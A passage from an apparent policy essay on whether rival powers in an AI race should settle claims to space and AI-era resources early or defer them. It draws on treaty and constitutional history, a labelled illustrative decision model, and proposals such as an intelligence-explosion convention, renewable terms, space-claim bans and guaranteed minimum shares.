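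They left open the harder question of whether a company can own the ice or metal it digs up on the Moon. The treaty bars countries from owning the Moon but has no clear rule on this. The Moon Agreement of 1979 was supposed to provide one. It called the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind, and its members agreed to set up an international system for managing them when exploitation was "about to become feasible".

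The 1979 Moon Agreement put off setting rules for mining the Moon until mining was about to become feasible. It didn't require anyone to decide when that point had come, and the countries most likely to be able to mine had little reason to join. Fewer than 20 countries are members, and the United States, Russia and China have never been among them. The agreement also put a review on the General Assembly's agenda for 1994, ten years after it took effect. No one was close to mining the Moon by then, and the review led to no change.

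Countries have since started to answer the question separately. A 2015 American law lets citizens own resources they extract in space, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. In 2020, the United States and seven partners signed the Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles for exploring space that treat extraction as compatible with the ban on national claims. More than 50 countries have now signed them, but China and Russia, which plan their own lunar base, haven't.

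As of 2026, the world still has no binding system for sharing space resources. A UN working group is drafting principles under a plan that runs until 2027, but they would be recommendations. Large-scale mining hasn't begun, so governments could still agree on rules before anyone has much to lose. But they already have a better idea of who would benefit than they had in 1979, and the countries with the best rockets have the least need to wait for the others.

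### Why constitutions leave questions open

Constitution writers face a similar choice about timing, and there are far more constitutions than treaties of this kind. Ginsburg and Dixon (2011), in *Deciding not to decide*, studied clauses that name a subject but leave the details to future legislators. For example, a constitution might state that the law will determine who can become a citizen.

They explain these clauses by two kinds of cost. *Decision costs* are the burdens of reaching an agreement, including negotiating time and the risk that one quarrel will ruin the whole constitution. *Error costs* are the losses from choosing an arrangement that turns out to be wrong. Leaving a question open reduces both, because people can agree that a subject needs rules without agreeing on the rules, and later legislators will know more.

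Error costs are a similar concept to option value, but decision costs give drafters another reason to wait. Two states might postpone a question even if they expected to learn nothing, because they couldn't settle it now without losing the rest of the treaty.

Ginsburg and Dixon looked at 120 subjects in 981 constitutions dating back to 1789. They found that 59% of the constitutions left at least one of these subjects to ordinary law, and that those constitutions left about four on average. Citizenship was the most common. Drafters also often postponed matters such as legislators' salaries and judges' retirement ages, where any fixed number would soon be out of date.

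Constitutions with more of these clauses also tended to last longer. Each additional clause was associated with about a 5% lower risk of the constitution being replaced, after adjusting for differences such as how democratic the country was. The clauses may not be the reason, since politicians who trust one another may find it easier to leave questions open and may also be less likely to replace their constitution. Ginsburg and Dixon expect that postponing too much would make a constitution less durable.

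Some people decided early and guessed wrong. At the American constitutional convention of 1787, southern delegates agreed to let Congress regulate trade by a simple majority. In return, Congress couldn't ban the import of slaves for twenty years. Some historians think the delegates expected the population to grow fastest in the southwest, which would have given them more votes by the time the protection ended. It grew fastest in the northwest instead, and Congress banned the import of slaves from the first day it was allowed to.

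In Taiwan in the 1990s, the opposition party pushed for limits on the president because it expected to do better in parliamentary elections. It then won the presidency in 2000, and the limits it had sought constrained it. The country may still have benefited, even if the party regretted the bargain, because politicians had designed checks on an office they didn't expect to hold.

### When nobody comes back to the question

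Postponed decisions often stay undecided. Afghanistan's 1964 constitution allowed political parties, but the country never passed the law needed to create them. Ginsburg and Dixon think this deepened the deadlock in its legislature and helped lead to a coup nine years later. Brazil's 1988 constitution needed 314 new laws and 56 other legislative acts, by one observer's count. Its divided congress left many of them unwritten, and the president, the courts and the states made some of the decisions instead.

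Iraq's 2005 constitution left most of the rules for sharing oil revenue to later laws. The parliament still hadn't passed a national oil law when Ginsburg and Dixon wrote about it, and the Kurdish region had meanwhile passed its own. The constitution also called for a committee to propose amendments within four months, but forming the committee took almost a year. The same groups still disagreed about the same issues, so planning an early review had only postponed the argument briefly.

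Putting off a decision for a long time can also fail, because people may get used to the existing rules. Canada's 1982 Charter of Rights allowed legislatures to override some of its protections, which was very controversial at first. By 2006, the rule had become so familiar that a proposal to restrict its use won little support. Brazil waited five years to vote on replacing its presidential system, and voters kept it. Still, the promise of that vote helped the losing side accept the constitution in 1988.

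Australia's constitution limited the damage from delay by including temporary rules for federal elections that applied until parliament replaced them. Parliament took one year to write a law on who could vote and seventeen to write one on voting procedures, but the country could hold elections throughout. Ginsburg and Dixon recommend such temporary rules when drafters postpone something important. However, a temporary rule can favour one side, which then has a reason to prevent its replacement.

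### Israel and South Africa

Israel's declaration of independence in May 1948 called for an elected assembly to adopt a constitution by 1 October. War made that date impossible. Voters elected the assembly in January 1949, but it turned itself into the country's parliament, the Knesset. Some members thought a new country still taking in many immigrants shouldn't bind its future citizens. Religious parties objected to a secular constitution, and Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion didn't want one either.

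In June 1950, the Knesset adopted the Harari Resolution, a compromise named after one of its members, Yizhar Harari. A committee would prepare the constitution one chapter at a time. Each chapter would be a separate "basic law", and together they would eventually form the constitution. The resolution set no deadline and didn't specify what the chapters should contain or what majority they would need.

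The first basic law came eight years later. Israel has passed more than a dozen since then, but it still has no complete constitution. In 1992, the Knesset voted 32 to 21 for a basic law protecting human dignity, with most of its 120 members absent. The Supreme Court ruled in 1995 that it could strike down ordinary laws that conflicted with the basic laws. In 2023, more than seventy years after the Knesset put off the constitution, Israelis held enormous protests over the limits of the court's power.

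The delay had benefits. Israel has held regular elections without a complete constitution, and an attempt to force one through in 1950 might have split the country when it was weakest. But the Knesset had left the decision to itself, and governments that held power under the existing rules had little reason to hurry. The Supreme Court then settled part of the question in a way that many Israelis never accepted.

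South Africa tied a postponed decision much more tightly to an earlier one. In 1993, the white minority government still controlled the army and civil service but expected to lose the country's first democratic election. The African National Congress (ANC) expected to win and didn't want an unelected group to write the permanent constitution. The government and other parties feared that a constitution written after the election would contain whatever the winner wanted.

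South Africa's negotiators agreed on an interim constitution that included 34 principles for the final one, such as regular elections, protected rights and independent courts. The new parliament would have two years to write the final text and pass it by a two-thirds majority. A new Constitutional Court would check the text against the principles, which parliament could not change. If parliament failed to pass a text, there would be a referendum and, if necessary, a new election. The interim constitution also guaranteed the larger parties a share in government for five years.

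The ANC won almost 63% of the vote in 1994, just short of the two thirds it needed to write the constitution alone. Parliament adopted a text in May 1996, but the Constitutional Court rejected it in September, partly because it gave the provinces substantially less power than they had under the interim constitution. Parliament changed the text, and in December the court approved the new version and President Nelson Mandela signed it.

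Land reform is an example of how the two stages worked together. According to Ginsburg and Dixon, the parties first disagreed about whether to protect existing property or let the state redistribute it. By 1996, negotiators were also worried that a badly designed reform could damage food production and exports. The final constitution required the state to help people gain access to land but left much of the method to parliament. Governments could then change the programme as they learned more, although many supporters of land reform have criticised the changes.

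The National Party, which had led the old government, gave up power but still got a constitution that followed the principles. It had secured the terms that mattered most to it in advance, while it had something to withhold. The court made those terms harder to ignore. But the ANC also had good reasons to respect the court's decision, because it needed a working economy, foreign investment and the cooperation of soldiers and officials it had inherited. The case is therefore weaker evidence about how a winner that needs none of these things would act.

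### What the cases can support

The table sets out what happened to the questions that people put off:

| Postponed question | Date or procedure | What happened | Who had gained by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power in the United Nations (1945) | The Assembly had to consider a review after ten years | No review conference | The five countries with vetoes kept them |
| Poland's western border (1945) | A peace settlement, with no date | Confirmed in 1990 | Poland, which had held the land for 45 years |
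| Length of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Majority decision after 25 years | Extended indefinitely in 1995 | The United States |
| Nuclear disarmament (1968) | Negotiations, with no deadline | Some cuts, but no abolition | The nuclear powers kept their weapons |
| Claims in Antarctica (1959) | Any main member could seek a review after 30 years | No review, but a separate ban on mining | Nobody gained much there |
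| Resources on the Moon (1979) | When mining was about to become feasible | No binding worldwide system by 2026 | Countries with strong space programmes |
| Israel's constitution (1950) | One chapter at a time, with no deadline | Still incomplete | The Knesset and later the Supreme Court |
| South Africa's constitution (1993) | Two years, fixed principles and a court | Finished in 1996 | The ANC |

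The parties most clearly reached a final settlement in South Africa and at the 1995 nuclear conference. Both had a deadline, but that can't be enough, because the UN Charter review had one too. South Africa's parliament faced a referendum and perhaps another election if it couldn't agree. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had to make a decision or leave its future in doubt. If the UN General Assembly did nothing, however, the Charter continued, which suited the countries that benefited from it most. It seems to help if failing to decide is uncomfortable for the side that prefers the existing arrangement.

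Delay did the least harm where nobody could take much in the meantime. In Antarctica, the treaty prevented countries from strengthening their claims, and the climate kept them from exploiting the land anyway. In Poland, armies and settlers had changed who held and lived on the land long before anyone signed the final settlement. Moorhouse warns that when a temporary agreement ends, the terms of the next one will favour whoever has become stronger. Poland fits that warning well, while South Africa's experience suggests that principles agreed in advance can limit the stronger side's advantage.

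These patterns come from a handful of famous cases, and other explanations fit several of them. For example, nuclear disarmament was harder than extending a treaty, and South Africa had leaders who wanted a peaceful transition. The selection of cases also matters. Fewer historians study proposals that failed before reaching a conference, and a list with more resource treaties or fewer constitutions would change the apparent success rate. The share of successes in the table is therefore not a meaningful estimate of the chance of a later settlement after an AI race.

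None of these negotiations followed a victory as complete as the one the diplomat fears. The American atomic monopoly came closest, but the United States had only a few bombs in 1946 and couldn't stop the Soviet Union from building its own without risking another war. The losing side in South Africa still had experienced officials and much of the country's wealth. The negotiators also had a lot of time. The Soviet Union needed four years to end the American monopoly, the Antarctic talks on mining took six, and the nuclear treaty's members had 25 years to prepare for their decision. An intelligence explosion could be over in less time than any of these.

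## How does the chance of settling later change the choice?

The diplomat's government can't estimate from the historical cases how likely it is to get a second chance to settle, but it can work out how likely that chance must be for waiting to make sense.

### A simple model

The following model is only an illustration. Its numbers are invented, and nobody has estimated the real ones.

Suppose two evenly matched governments each score the future from 0 to 100. If they never agree, each expects an average score of N = 20 across the futures in which it wins and those in which it loses. An early settlement that holds is worth E = 60 to each. A later settlement is worth L = 90, because they will know more by then and have had time to reflect.

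The chance that a later settlement window opens is q, which the diplomat's government puts at 30%. The chance that the two sides reach an early settlement and that it holds is s, which it puts at 50%. If an early attempt fails, they never get another chance. Then:

value of waiting = N + q × (L − N)

value of trying now = N + s × (E − N)

Waiting is worth 41 and trying now is worth 40. That is effectively a tie, since every number is a guess. The two are exactly equal when:

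q = s × (E − N) / (L − N)

The break-even value here is about 0.29. A later settlement would improve on no deal by 70 points and an early one by only 40, so waiting can be better even if the later chance is much smaller than the early one. If the early attempt had an 80% chance of success, the break-even value would rise to 0.46.

In the model, the two sides settle if a later window opens. A government that counts early treaties only if they hold should count later ones the same way. If it thinks later talks are 60% likely but would produce a lasting settlement only half the time, it should set the chance of settling later at 30%. If it used 60%, it would value waiting at 62 instead of 41.

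The table changes one assumption at a time:

| What changes | Waiting | Trying now | Waiting is better if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41 | 40 | 0.29 |
| A failed attempt leaves the later chance intact | 41 | 50.5 | 0.57 |
| The later settlement is worth only 50 | 29 | 40 | 0.67 |
| An interim agreement raises q to 0.5 | 55 | 40 | 0.29 |

### If a failed attempt isn't the end

If the states can fail now and still settle later, an early attempt becomes much more attractive. Half the time, they get the early settlement, worth 60. The other half, they are back where they would have been if they had waited, which is worth 41. An early attempt is therefore worth 50.5 on average.

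The chance of early success no longer affects which choice is better. An attempt can only replace waiting with a settlement worth 60, so it is worth making whenever waiting is worth less than 60, which holds when q is below about 0.57. Even an attempt with a 5% chance of success would be worthwhile if it had no downside.

A failed attempt may reduce the chance of settling later, though, because each side might decide that the other was never serious, or learn how badly the other needs a deal. This matters more if the later chance was high to begin with. If q is 50%, waiting is worth 55, and trying now is better only if a failure leaves at least a 43% chance of settling later. If q is 30%, trying now is about as good as waiting even if a failure destroys nearly all of the later chance.

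The value of trying now also depends on how the attempt fails. If the talks collapse in 2029, the two sides can meet again in 2031, but if they sign a treaty and the winner breaks it after the race, there may be nobody left to negotiate with. If half the failures are of each type, trying now is worth about 45 and the break-even value of q is 0.38. A second chance can also come late, as it did after the Baruch plan failed.

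### If the later terms are worse

A later settlement might be better informed but still worse for the states, because one of them will be negotiating from weakness. If the average value of a later settlement falls from 90 to 50, waiting is better only when a later settlement is more than about 67% likely. If a failed early attempt also does not reduce the chance of settling later, the states should try now however high that chance is, because the early settlement is worth more.

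The case for waiting therefore depends on two claims, that the states will be able to settle later and that the settlement will still be good. Evidence for one isn't necessarily evidence for the other. For example, a winner that wants other countries to accept its rule might be very willing to talk but offer them very little.

On some questions, states gain little by waiting, even if the later terms are fair. Ginsburg and Dixon cite the legal scholar David Strauss's point that settling some constitutional rules matters far more than settling them correctly. Traffic rules for spacecraft might be an example. If an early agreement on these were worth 85 and a later one 90, and a failed attempt did no harm, the states should wait only if they were more than 93% sure of a later agreement.

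### Making it safer to wait

An interim agreement that raises the chance of settling later from 30% to 50% makes waiting worth 55, which is 14 points more than waiting without one. The agreement is therefore worth having if its burdens, such as inspections or lost progress, set each side back by less than 14 points. If the states have only an even chance of reaching it and failure does no harm, trying for it is worth 48 before subtracting those burdens.

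The states could try for an early settlement and fall back on an interim agreement if that fails. If the interim agreement would certainly still be available, this plan is worth 57.5, more than either option on its own.

They could also improve what happens if they never settle. Suppose each side made commitments that would leave the loser reasonably secure, raising N from 20 to 40. Waiting would then be worth 55, even if the chance of settling later stayed at 30%. Australia's temporary election rules did something similar on a much smaller scale.

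### When a later chance is certain

If the states were certain of a later settlement worth 90, they should wait, because an early one is worth at most 60. The important exception is a settlement whose benefits depend on not knowing who will win.

If the only benefit is sharing the risk of losing, a guaranteed meeting with the winner would be worthless. In the illustration, L would fall to 20, the value of no deal, and waiting would be worth 20 whatever q is.

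Moral reflection, one of the main reasons for waiting, can also remove a reason to trade. Moorhouse gives the example of Ava and Ben, who will each have 50 units of resources. There is a 10% chance that a certain moral theory is correct, in which case Ava thinks each unit can do 100 times as much good. Ben values units the same either way. He agrees to give her all 50 of his units if the theory proves correct, and she agrees to give him 6 of hers if it doesn't. By her measure, the good she can expect to do rises from 545 to about 1,040, while his expected resources rise from 50 to 50.4.

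Once people know whether the theory is correct, Ava and Ben can't make this trade, because one of them would be giving units away. Two great powers could trade in the same way, but Moorhouse points out that if they are about equally rich, neither can do much more than double its resources in the case it cares about most.

### When there is no later chance

If the states will never get another chance to settle, waiting is worth 20. An early settlement worth 60 is much better, and even one worth 30 would be worth signing if it was likely enough to hold. The one worth 30 falls 60 points short of what the states could have designed after a century of reflection, but that better settlement isn't available to them.

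In a 1969 essay, the economist Harold Demsetz called this way of judging policies the "nirvana viewpoint". Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021) describes his argument that economists too often compare a flawed institution with an ideal one, when the real choice is between flawed institutions.

The same standard applies to people who favour settling early. They should count the ways a real treaty could go wrong, including ways that would leave the states worse off than not signing. Iraq is a warning. According to Ginsburg and Dixon, the United States pushed for a finished constitution by a fixed date in 2005, although the main factions hadn't reached agreement and Iraqi leaders wanted more time. Ginsburg and Dixon write that the rush arguably hastened the country's descent into civil war.

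Suppose a failed settlement would leave each state with 5 points instead of 20. With no later chance to settle, the states should try now only if the chance of success is above about 27%. So a state can reasonably refuse an early treaty even if it never expects another offer, but it needs to show that the treaty is dangerous, not just imperfect.

### Choosing what can't wait

Most real cases fall between these extremes, and different parts of a settlement may have different deadlines. *When to Commit and When to Defer* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies decisions in which information improves while some choices expire. It compares what the decision-maker would gain by choosing with better information with what it would lose by waiting. If the gain is at least as large as the loss, the decision-maker can focus for now on the choices that are about to expire, without necessarily taking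 them all, and leave the others until it knows more.

Liu and colleagues give the example of a business that orders stock on Mondays and Thursdays. A better sales forecast arrives on Thursday, but by then the cheap supplier has stopped taking orders and only a more expensive one still accepts them. On Monday, the business only has to decide how much to order from the cheap supplier. But waiting costs more if the expensive supplier adds a surcharge for late orders. In their simulation, once the surcharge is above about 0.54 per unit, the business should sometimes order from the expensive supplier on Monday too.

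For the diplomat, the equal split is like the cheap supplier's offer, because her rival may withdraw it once one side is clearly ahead. The two governments could decide later what each will do with its half, as long as nobody uses up the resources in the meantime. But the diplomat, unlike the business, doesn't know how long the offer will last, and her rival can choose when to stop negotiating.

### How the states change their own chances

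So far, we have treated q, the chance of settling later, as fixed, but both governments influence it. Suppose they wait and race as hard as they can. Each may be improving its own chance of winning, but together they make it more likely that the race ends with a winner who has no need to negotiate. If this cuts q from 30% to 20%, waiting is worth only 34, and they should have tried to settle early.

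The states can also reconsider each year instead of choosing once between settling now and settling after the race. Suppose that by next year they will understand the terms better, but there is a 20% chance that one of them will have lost interest in talking. If next year's talks would succeed half the time and the states would have no later chance to settle, the settlement would have to be worth at least 70 to justify the delay, up from 60 today. The states might learn enough for that in a year when researchers work out how to verify a treaty, but probably not in a year spent waiting for the other side to propose talks.

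People sometimes describe waiting as keeping an option, like a financial option that gives its owner the right to buy something later. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models when companies should adopt AI, cites Adner and Levinthal (2004) to warn that a decision made in stages isn't always a real option. It is one only if the decision-maker has a credible right to act later, a limit on its losses, and a meaningful decision still to make.

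A government that expects to win may have all of these, since it can call for talks whenever it likes, but one that expects to lose has no right to a meeting and could lose almost everything. If the leader says they can talk after the race, the trailing government should raise its estimate of q only when the leader also does something that would make those talks harder to refuse, such as leaving part of its chip production in other countries.

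### The leader and the laggard

The two governments may therefore disagree about timing even if they agree on every probability. Suppose one is now well ahead and expects 50 points without a deal, while the other expects only 5. To isolate this difference, suppose also that the early and later settlements are still worth 60 and 90 points to each government, and that a failed early attempt ends all talks.

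| | Without a deal | Waiting | Trying now | Waiting is better if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 50 | 62 | 55 | 0.13 |
| Laggard | 5 | 30.5 | 32.5 | 0.32 |

With a 30% chance of settling later, the leader prefers to wait and the laggard prefers to try now. The leader can wait for a fairly unlikely settlement because it does well enough without one. If the later terms would favour the leader, the two sides will disagree even more. For instance, if a later settlement would be worth 50 to the laggard, the laggard should wait only when the chance of that settlement is above 61%.

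The laggard could offer the leader a larger share to persuade it to settle now, as in Moorhouse's model. Suppose the two can transfer points freely. If an early settlement were certain to hold, the leader would want just over 62 points, and the laggard would still clearly prefer giving up that many to waiting. But if the settlement has only an even chance of success, the leader would want at least 74, while the laggard would rather wait than give it more than 64, so no offer would satisfy both.

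The leader and the laggard can make a deal only if it has at least about a 58% chance of success. So the laggard might do more to win the leader over by proposing better inspections than by offering a larger share.

### An impartial observer

Someone who doesn't care which country wins could judge the timing differently from both governments. In Moorhouse's model, such a person should want the earliest possible deal if they want to maximise the surplus, whatever the chance of settling later. The leader may gain by holding out, but an impartial person has no reason to value this gain above the laggard's loss.

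This conclusion depends on what the onlooker wants to maximise. An onlooker who cared only about total resources would see no benefit in an early deal, because it doesn't increase them. Moorhouse's other impartial reasons for a deal, such as less concentrated power and more variety in moral views, don't depend on the parties' fear of losing. The conclusion also assumes that the terms of a deal don't improve with time.

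If the terms do improve, impartial observers can disagree about whether to wait. An observer who adds up the leader's and laggard's scores in the table above gets 92.5 for waiting and 87.5 for trying now, so she would wait. One who cares most about whoever does worst would try now, since the laggard then gets 32.5 instead of 30.5.

An impartial observer also has to consider people outside the two countries. Suppose an early attempt at a settlement has a 50% chance of success, and its failure ends all talks. One observer might think that either winner would govern tolerably well, and that an early treaty would mostly entrench the two governments' current aims. If she values no deal at 50, an early settlement at 55 and a later one at 95, she should wait even if a later settlement is only 6% likely. Another observer might fear a single ruler above all, and value the same outcomes at 5, 60 and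 75. She should wait only if a later settlement is more than 39% likely.

The governments may also count only their own losses if the race causes a disaster, while an impartial observer counts everyone's. That would give the observer an extra reason to want an early settlement if it slows the race, and to oppose one if it starts a rush before the negotiating date.

### What the model leaves out

The model has only two parties. If a settlement needed the consent of five governments, and each had an independent 87% chance of agreeing, all five would agree only about half the time. A later settlement might need the consent of more governments than an early one if other countries have become powerful by then. It might instead need only the winner's consent if nobody else still matters.

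The model also treats a settlement as a single package, although the parties could leave out whatever divides them most. In Kenya in 2010, abortion became the most widely debated issue in a new constitution, and many observers feared voters would reject the whole document. Voters approved it with 67% of the vote, but Ginsburg and Dixon think the result was arguably much closer than it would have been if the text had avoided the subject. Suppose that dropping one divisive question lowers the value of an early settlement from 60 to 55 but raises its chance of success from 50% to 70%. The expected value of trying now then rises from 40 to 44.5.

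Another simplification is that the chance of settling later doesn't depend on how badly the race turns out. In reality, later talks are more likely if the race ends with the two sides roughly balanced, when neither would do very badly even without a settlement. Suppose the race has a 30% chance of ending in balance, with no deal then worth 48 points, and a 70% chance of ending in domination, with no deal then worth 8. The average value of no deal is still 20. But if the states can settle later only when they are balanced, waiting is worth 32.6 instead of 41, because they can't settle in the case where they need it most.

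The early and later chances may also be linked, because governments that distrust each other too much to settle now may still distrust each other later. Suppose the later chance is 50% where an early attempt would succeed and 10% where it would fail. Waiting is still worth 41. If a failed attempt does no further damage, trying now is worth 43.5, which is still slightly better than waiting. This is down from 50.5 because the chance of settling after a failed attempt is 10% instead of 30%.

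Finally, people may agree on all the probabilities but disagree about what the settlements are worth. One of the diplomat's advisers might think reflection would improve a settlement enormously, and value a later one at 90. Another might doubt that reflection would help, and value it at 60. In the original version of the model, the first should wait if a later settlement is more than 29% likely, and the second only if it is more than 50% likely. A third adviser might think a treaty between two governments would be so unfair to everyone else that it was worth only 25. He should wait even if a later settlement is 4% likely.

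Ginsburg and Dixon observe that drafters have more reason to defer a decision when they expect their constitution to last, because mistakes then matter for longer and people have more time to discover them. But they add that a long expected life can also make agreement harder to reach. The advisers' disagreement about the value of a settlement would matter more if the settlement were meant to last for centuries than if it were an ordinary treaty, and better forecasts of who will win the race wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

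## What can be agreed now while the rest is left open?

The diplomat's advisers may never agree on how much a later settlement would be worth, but they could still support a smaller agreement that settles a few points now and leaves the rest open. Researchers have suggested several designs, which the two governments could combine.

### A convention planned in advance

MacAskill's proposed convention on the intelligence explosion would set when the rivals negotiate, but not what they decide. A panel of experts would decide whether an intelligence explosion has begun. It could look at AI test results, investment in AI and figures for the whole economy, though these would only be guidelines.

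He wants the panel to act before AI poses a serious risk of taking over, and while other countries still have some power over the leader because they could steal its models, refuse to sell it essential equipment or even threaten nuclear retaliation. But the panel should wait until politicians can see that an explosion may be close and AI is good enough to help the delegates think.

Once the panel declared that the threshold had been crossed, the United States would stop developing frontier AI for a month, as it had promised. Any other country could send delegates if it also paused, let others verify this, and didn't try to steal models or do anything similarly aggressive. The delegates would draft treaties on subjects that have few rules today, such as limits on further AI development, new weapons, the rights of digital minds, energy from the Sun, and the deuterium in the oceans, which could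 fuel fusion power.

The invitation may give a country that is behind little influence. Its delegates could give their views, but MacAskill expects that the United States would probably still make the final decisions, because he doubts it would accept anything else. The delegates would have only what their countries could still offer or threaten, whereas every country at the 1995 conference on nuclear weapons had a vote to bargain with. If the panel made its declaration late, that leverage could be gone, making attendance pointless.

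The leader may also refuse to pause when the time comes. MacAskill replies that a pause would make other countries less likely to steal the leader's models, cut off its supplies or attack it. He adds that political leaders may fear losing their positions in an upheaval, and that many care about more than their country's narrow interest. The first reply is the most persuasive because it doesn't depend on the leader's character, but it works only while the threats are believable.

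AI researchers could put pressure on the leader too. MacAskill imagines a union whose members pledge to stop work after the threshold unless the United States follows the plan. The threat could be powerful while AI companies need human researchers, but it would weaken as AI took over the researchers' work.

A leader that is far enough ahead can pause for a month and keep most of its lead, even if its rival secretly carries on. In the earlier example, AI research effort grows 25-fold a year, and a leader seven months ahead has about 6.5 times its rival's research effort. A one-month pause that the rival ignores would reduce that ratio to about 5, and a six-month pause would reduce it to 1.3. Longer pauses therefore need much better inspections.

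The plan also depends on the speed of the explosion. If it took days or weeks, the delegates would arrive too late, and if it took decades, ordinary diplomacy might be enough. MacAskill thinks several months or a few years is most likely. He suggests that governments could prepare for a faster explosion by agreeing beforehand to start the pause as soon as AI crosses the threshold.

Enforcement is a harder problem. The United States might soon be powerful enough to ignore whatever the convention agreed. MacAskill replies that the United States might keep its word anyway, or that the delegates could require all further AI development to take place in an international project. Other countries would have to trust the United States to keep its word, while an international project would require it to accept much more than a month's pause. The convention would give countries a set time to work on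 enforcement but wouldn't make it any easier.

The panel could also be wrong. One reader of the proposal worries that AI might meet some benchmark and trigger the convention even though no explosion was under way. The same reader thinks some countries might make larger concessions because they never expect to have to honour them. That could help the diplomat collect signatures, but she would have less reason to rely on them.

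MacAskill thinks the best alternative to the convention is to agree on substantive rules as soon as possible. He prefers the convention because delegates would know more and have better advice from AI. He also expects that planning it would encourage people to work on the rules earlier, just as drafters often write much of a constitution before the official meeting.

### Terms that have to be renewed

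The delegates wouldn't have to finish everything in a month. They could adopt a one-year constitution, as Forethought suggests in *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, without deciding in advance how long humanity should reflect. People might want thousands of years if they insisted on thinking everything through themselves, or only months if they were willing to rely on AI advisers.

One reader objected that ever longer constitutions could become a gradual lock-in. For example, suppose a one-year constitution creates a council to inspect AI projects, and the next one extends the council's term to ten years. By the end of that term, the council may employ every qualified inspector and control the systems that any successor would need. The parties could still vote on renewal, but they would have nobody to replace the council with.

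Much depends on what happens if the parties can't agree on a renewal. If the temporary rules lapse, the side that would do best without them can threaten to let them expire unless it gets better terms. If the rules continue automatically, whoever benefits from them can block any change, as the permanent members of the UN Security Council can.

The two states could instead choose a fallback that both would find uncomfortable, so that each would have a reason to keep negotiating. For example, they could agree that if they fail to renew, neither may add computing power for AI or claim anything in space until they do. They could also require the consent of all the original parties to make any term longer than the last, which would partly answer the reader's objection.

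Short terms are risky too, because each renewal can fail. If each renewal has an independent 90% chance of success, an arrangement renewed every year has about a 35% chance of getting through ten renewals. One that needs only two renewals in the same period has an 81% chance. Longer terms would leave the states with any bad rules for longer, but would give them fewer occasions to disagree about renewal.

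### Fixed terms and review clauses

A more conventional treaty could last for decades and then come up for review. In *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?*, Moorhouse considers a first deal that covers only resources likely to be useful within about 20 years. The parties would commit to negotiating everything else near the end of that period. This makes signing less dangerous for a government that doesn't know how its values or decision-making will change, especially if its leaders don't fully trust the AI advice they get.

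Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) recommends that major new laws and institutions expire unless people reauthorise them. Thomas Jefferson similarly thought that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years, because the earth belonged to the living generation.

Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites, started under temporary agreements. Its members began negotiating permanent ones after five years, and these took effect four years later. Forethought says the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

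Moorhouse's main objection is that the terms set at the review will favour whoever is stronger by then, so the parties lose much of what they would have gained from a longer deal. They may also race to gain strength before the review, and the original treaty could then fall apart.

Intelsat shows that a review can also weaken the leading country. The United States began with about 61% of the votes, and the permanent agreements capped every member at 40%. But the United States still needed the other members because it wanted a global network, whereas a country that had won an AI race might not need other countries.

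Calendar years may also be the wrong way to measure a treaty's term. If the two states' use of resources doubled every year, a ten-year treaty would govern only about 0.1% of everything they used in the first twenty years, leaving the rest to the review. Forethought suggests that a term could instead end after a certain amount of computation, so that it would expire sooner if AI progressed faster. But a state that wanted an early review could bring it forward by running more computers, unless the treaty also limited how many each side could run.

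The objection about power is less serious if the review can't change each side's basic share. For instance, the parties might reopen the rules for trade and inspections every twenty years, but not the equal split.

### Bans on irreversible steps

The two states could also promise not to claim certain things yet. For example, a ban on claiming resources in space would leave open who eventually gets them.

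Forethought describes several forms such a rule could take. Governments could forbid certain claims outright, require international approval for them, or promote a norm against them. The rule could cover objects in orbit, resources elsewhere in the Solar System, or everything beyond it. A new space treaty could include a clause that allowed travel beyond the Solar System only by international agreement or for verified scientific purposes. Forethought thinks this clause might be added without much opposition. Few governments expect anyone to settle other stars within the next few decades, so a small clause would be easier to pass, though it would also be harder to get governments to negotiate seriously.

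Governments could agree now on rules that take effect only later, such as when an intelligence explosion begins or when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of the Earth's. Governments would give up nothing today under such a rule. But if the space economy doubled every six months and the Earth's didn't grow, it would go from 1% to 100% in a little over three years. Governments would need to have inspectors and penalties ready before the rule took effect.

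A ban could also make the race less intense by removing an enormous prize. Forethought estimates that if countries agreed not to seize space resources in the near term, the ceiling on industrial growth would be about a billion times lower. But the same figure indicates how much a state could gain by cheating. Other countries could see large launches, but they might not know whether a scientific probe also carried equipment for building factories.

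A ban also favors some parties over others. It preserves the advantages of whichever country is strongest on Earth and does the most harm to a country whose best chance of catching up is in space. A government that expects to lead in rocket launches will want compensation for giving up that lead.

The states also need a way to end the ban. If every party has to consent, one of them can keep it in place forever. If it ends on a fixed date, every party has a reason to prepare to rush ahead on that date. Antarctica's mining ban partly avoids both problems because its review date doesn't end it, but nobody has yet had much reason to break it.

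### Guaranteed minimum shares

The states could guarantee each other a minimum and leave the rest to the race or to later talks. Moorhouse doesn't calculate how much of the insurance this would provide, but his model of two powers allows an estimate. Suppose the race is even and the winner takes all of the 10,000 units except the loser's guaranteed share. The table gives the certain amount each side would value as highly as this gamble.

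| Loser's guaranteed share | Value to each side today with logarithmic utility | Value to each side today with square-root utility |
|---|---|---|
| None (the loser keeps 1 unit) | 100 | 2,550 |
| 1% | 995 | 2,997 |
| 10% | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| 30% | 4,583 | 4,791 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 5,000 |

A guarantee of only 10% is therefore worth 60% to 80% as much to each side as an equal split. It should also be easier to enforce, since a winner that keeps 90% has less to gain by breaking the treaty. But it would do much less to slow the race. In the simple contest described earlier, a 90/10 split cuts each side's spending by only a fifth, while an equal split eliminates it.

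The guarantee could fail because of its wording. A winner might offer the loser 10% of what existed when they signed and keep all the growth since then. It might hand over a tenth of the stars but control the only way to reach them. The loser would also need protection from attack, or its share would be worth little.

The United States could instead pledge to share power and benefits if China lets it go through the intelligence explosion alone and at a safer pace. Inspectors could check compliance by tracking computing power or AI researchers. Forethought argues that the United States should prefer 80% of a very large total to an 80% chance of everything and a 20% chance of nothing. This holds if the United States is at all risk-averse, but a risk-neutral government would value the two options equally.

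China would give up its position first and receive its share later, so it would be relying on the winner to keep its promise. It would be safer if it received something in the meantime, such as copies of the models or control of factories that the American project needed.

### The Windfall Clause

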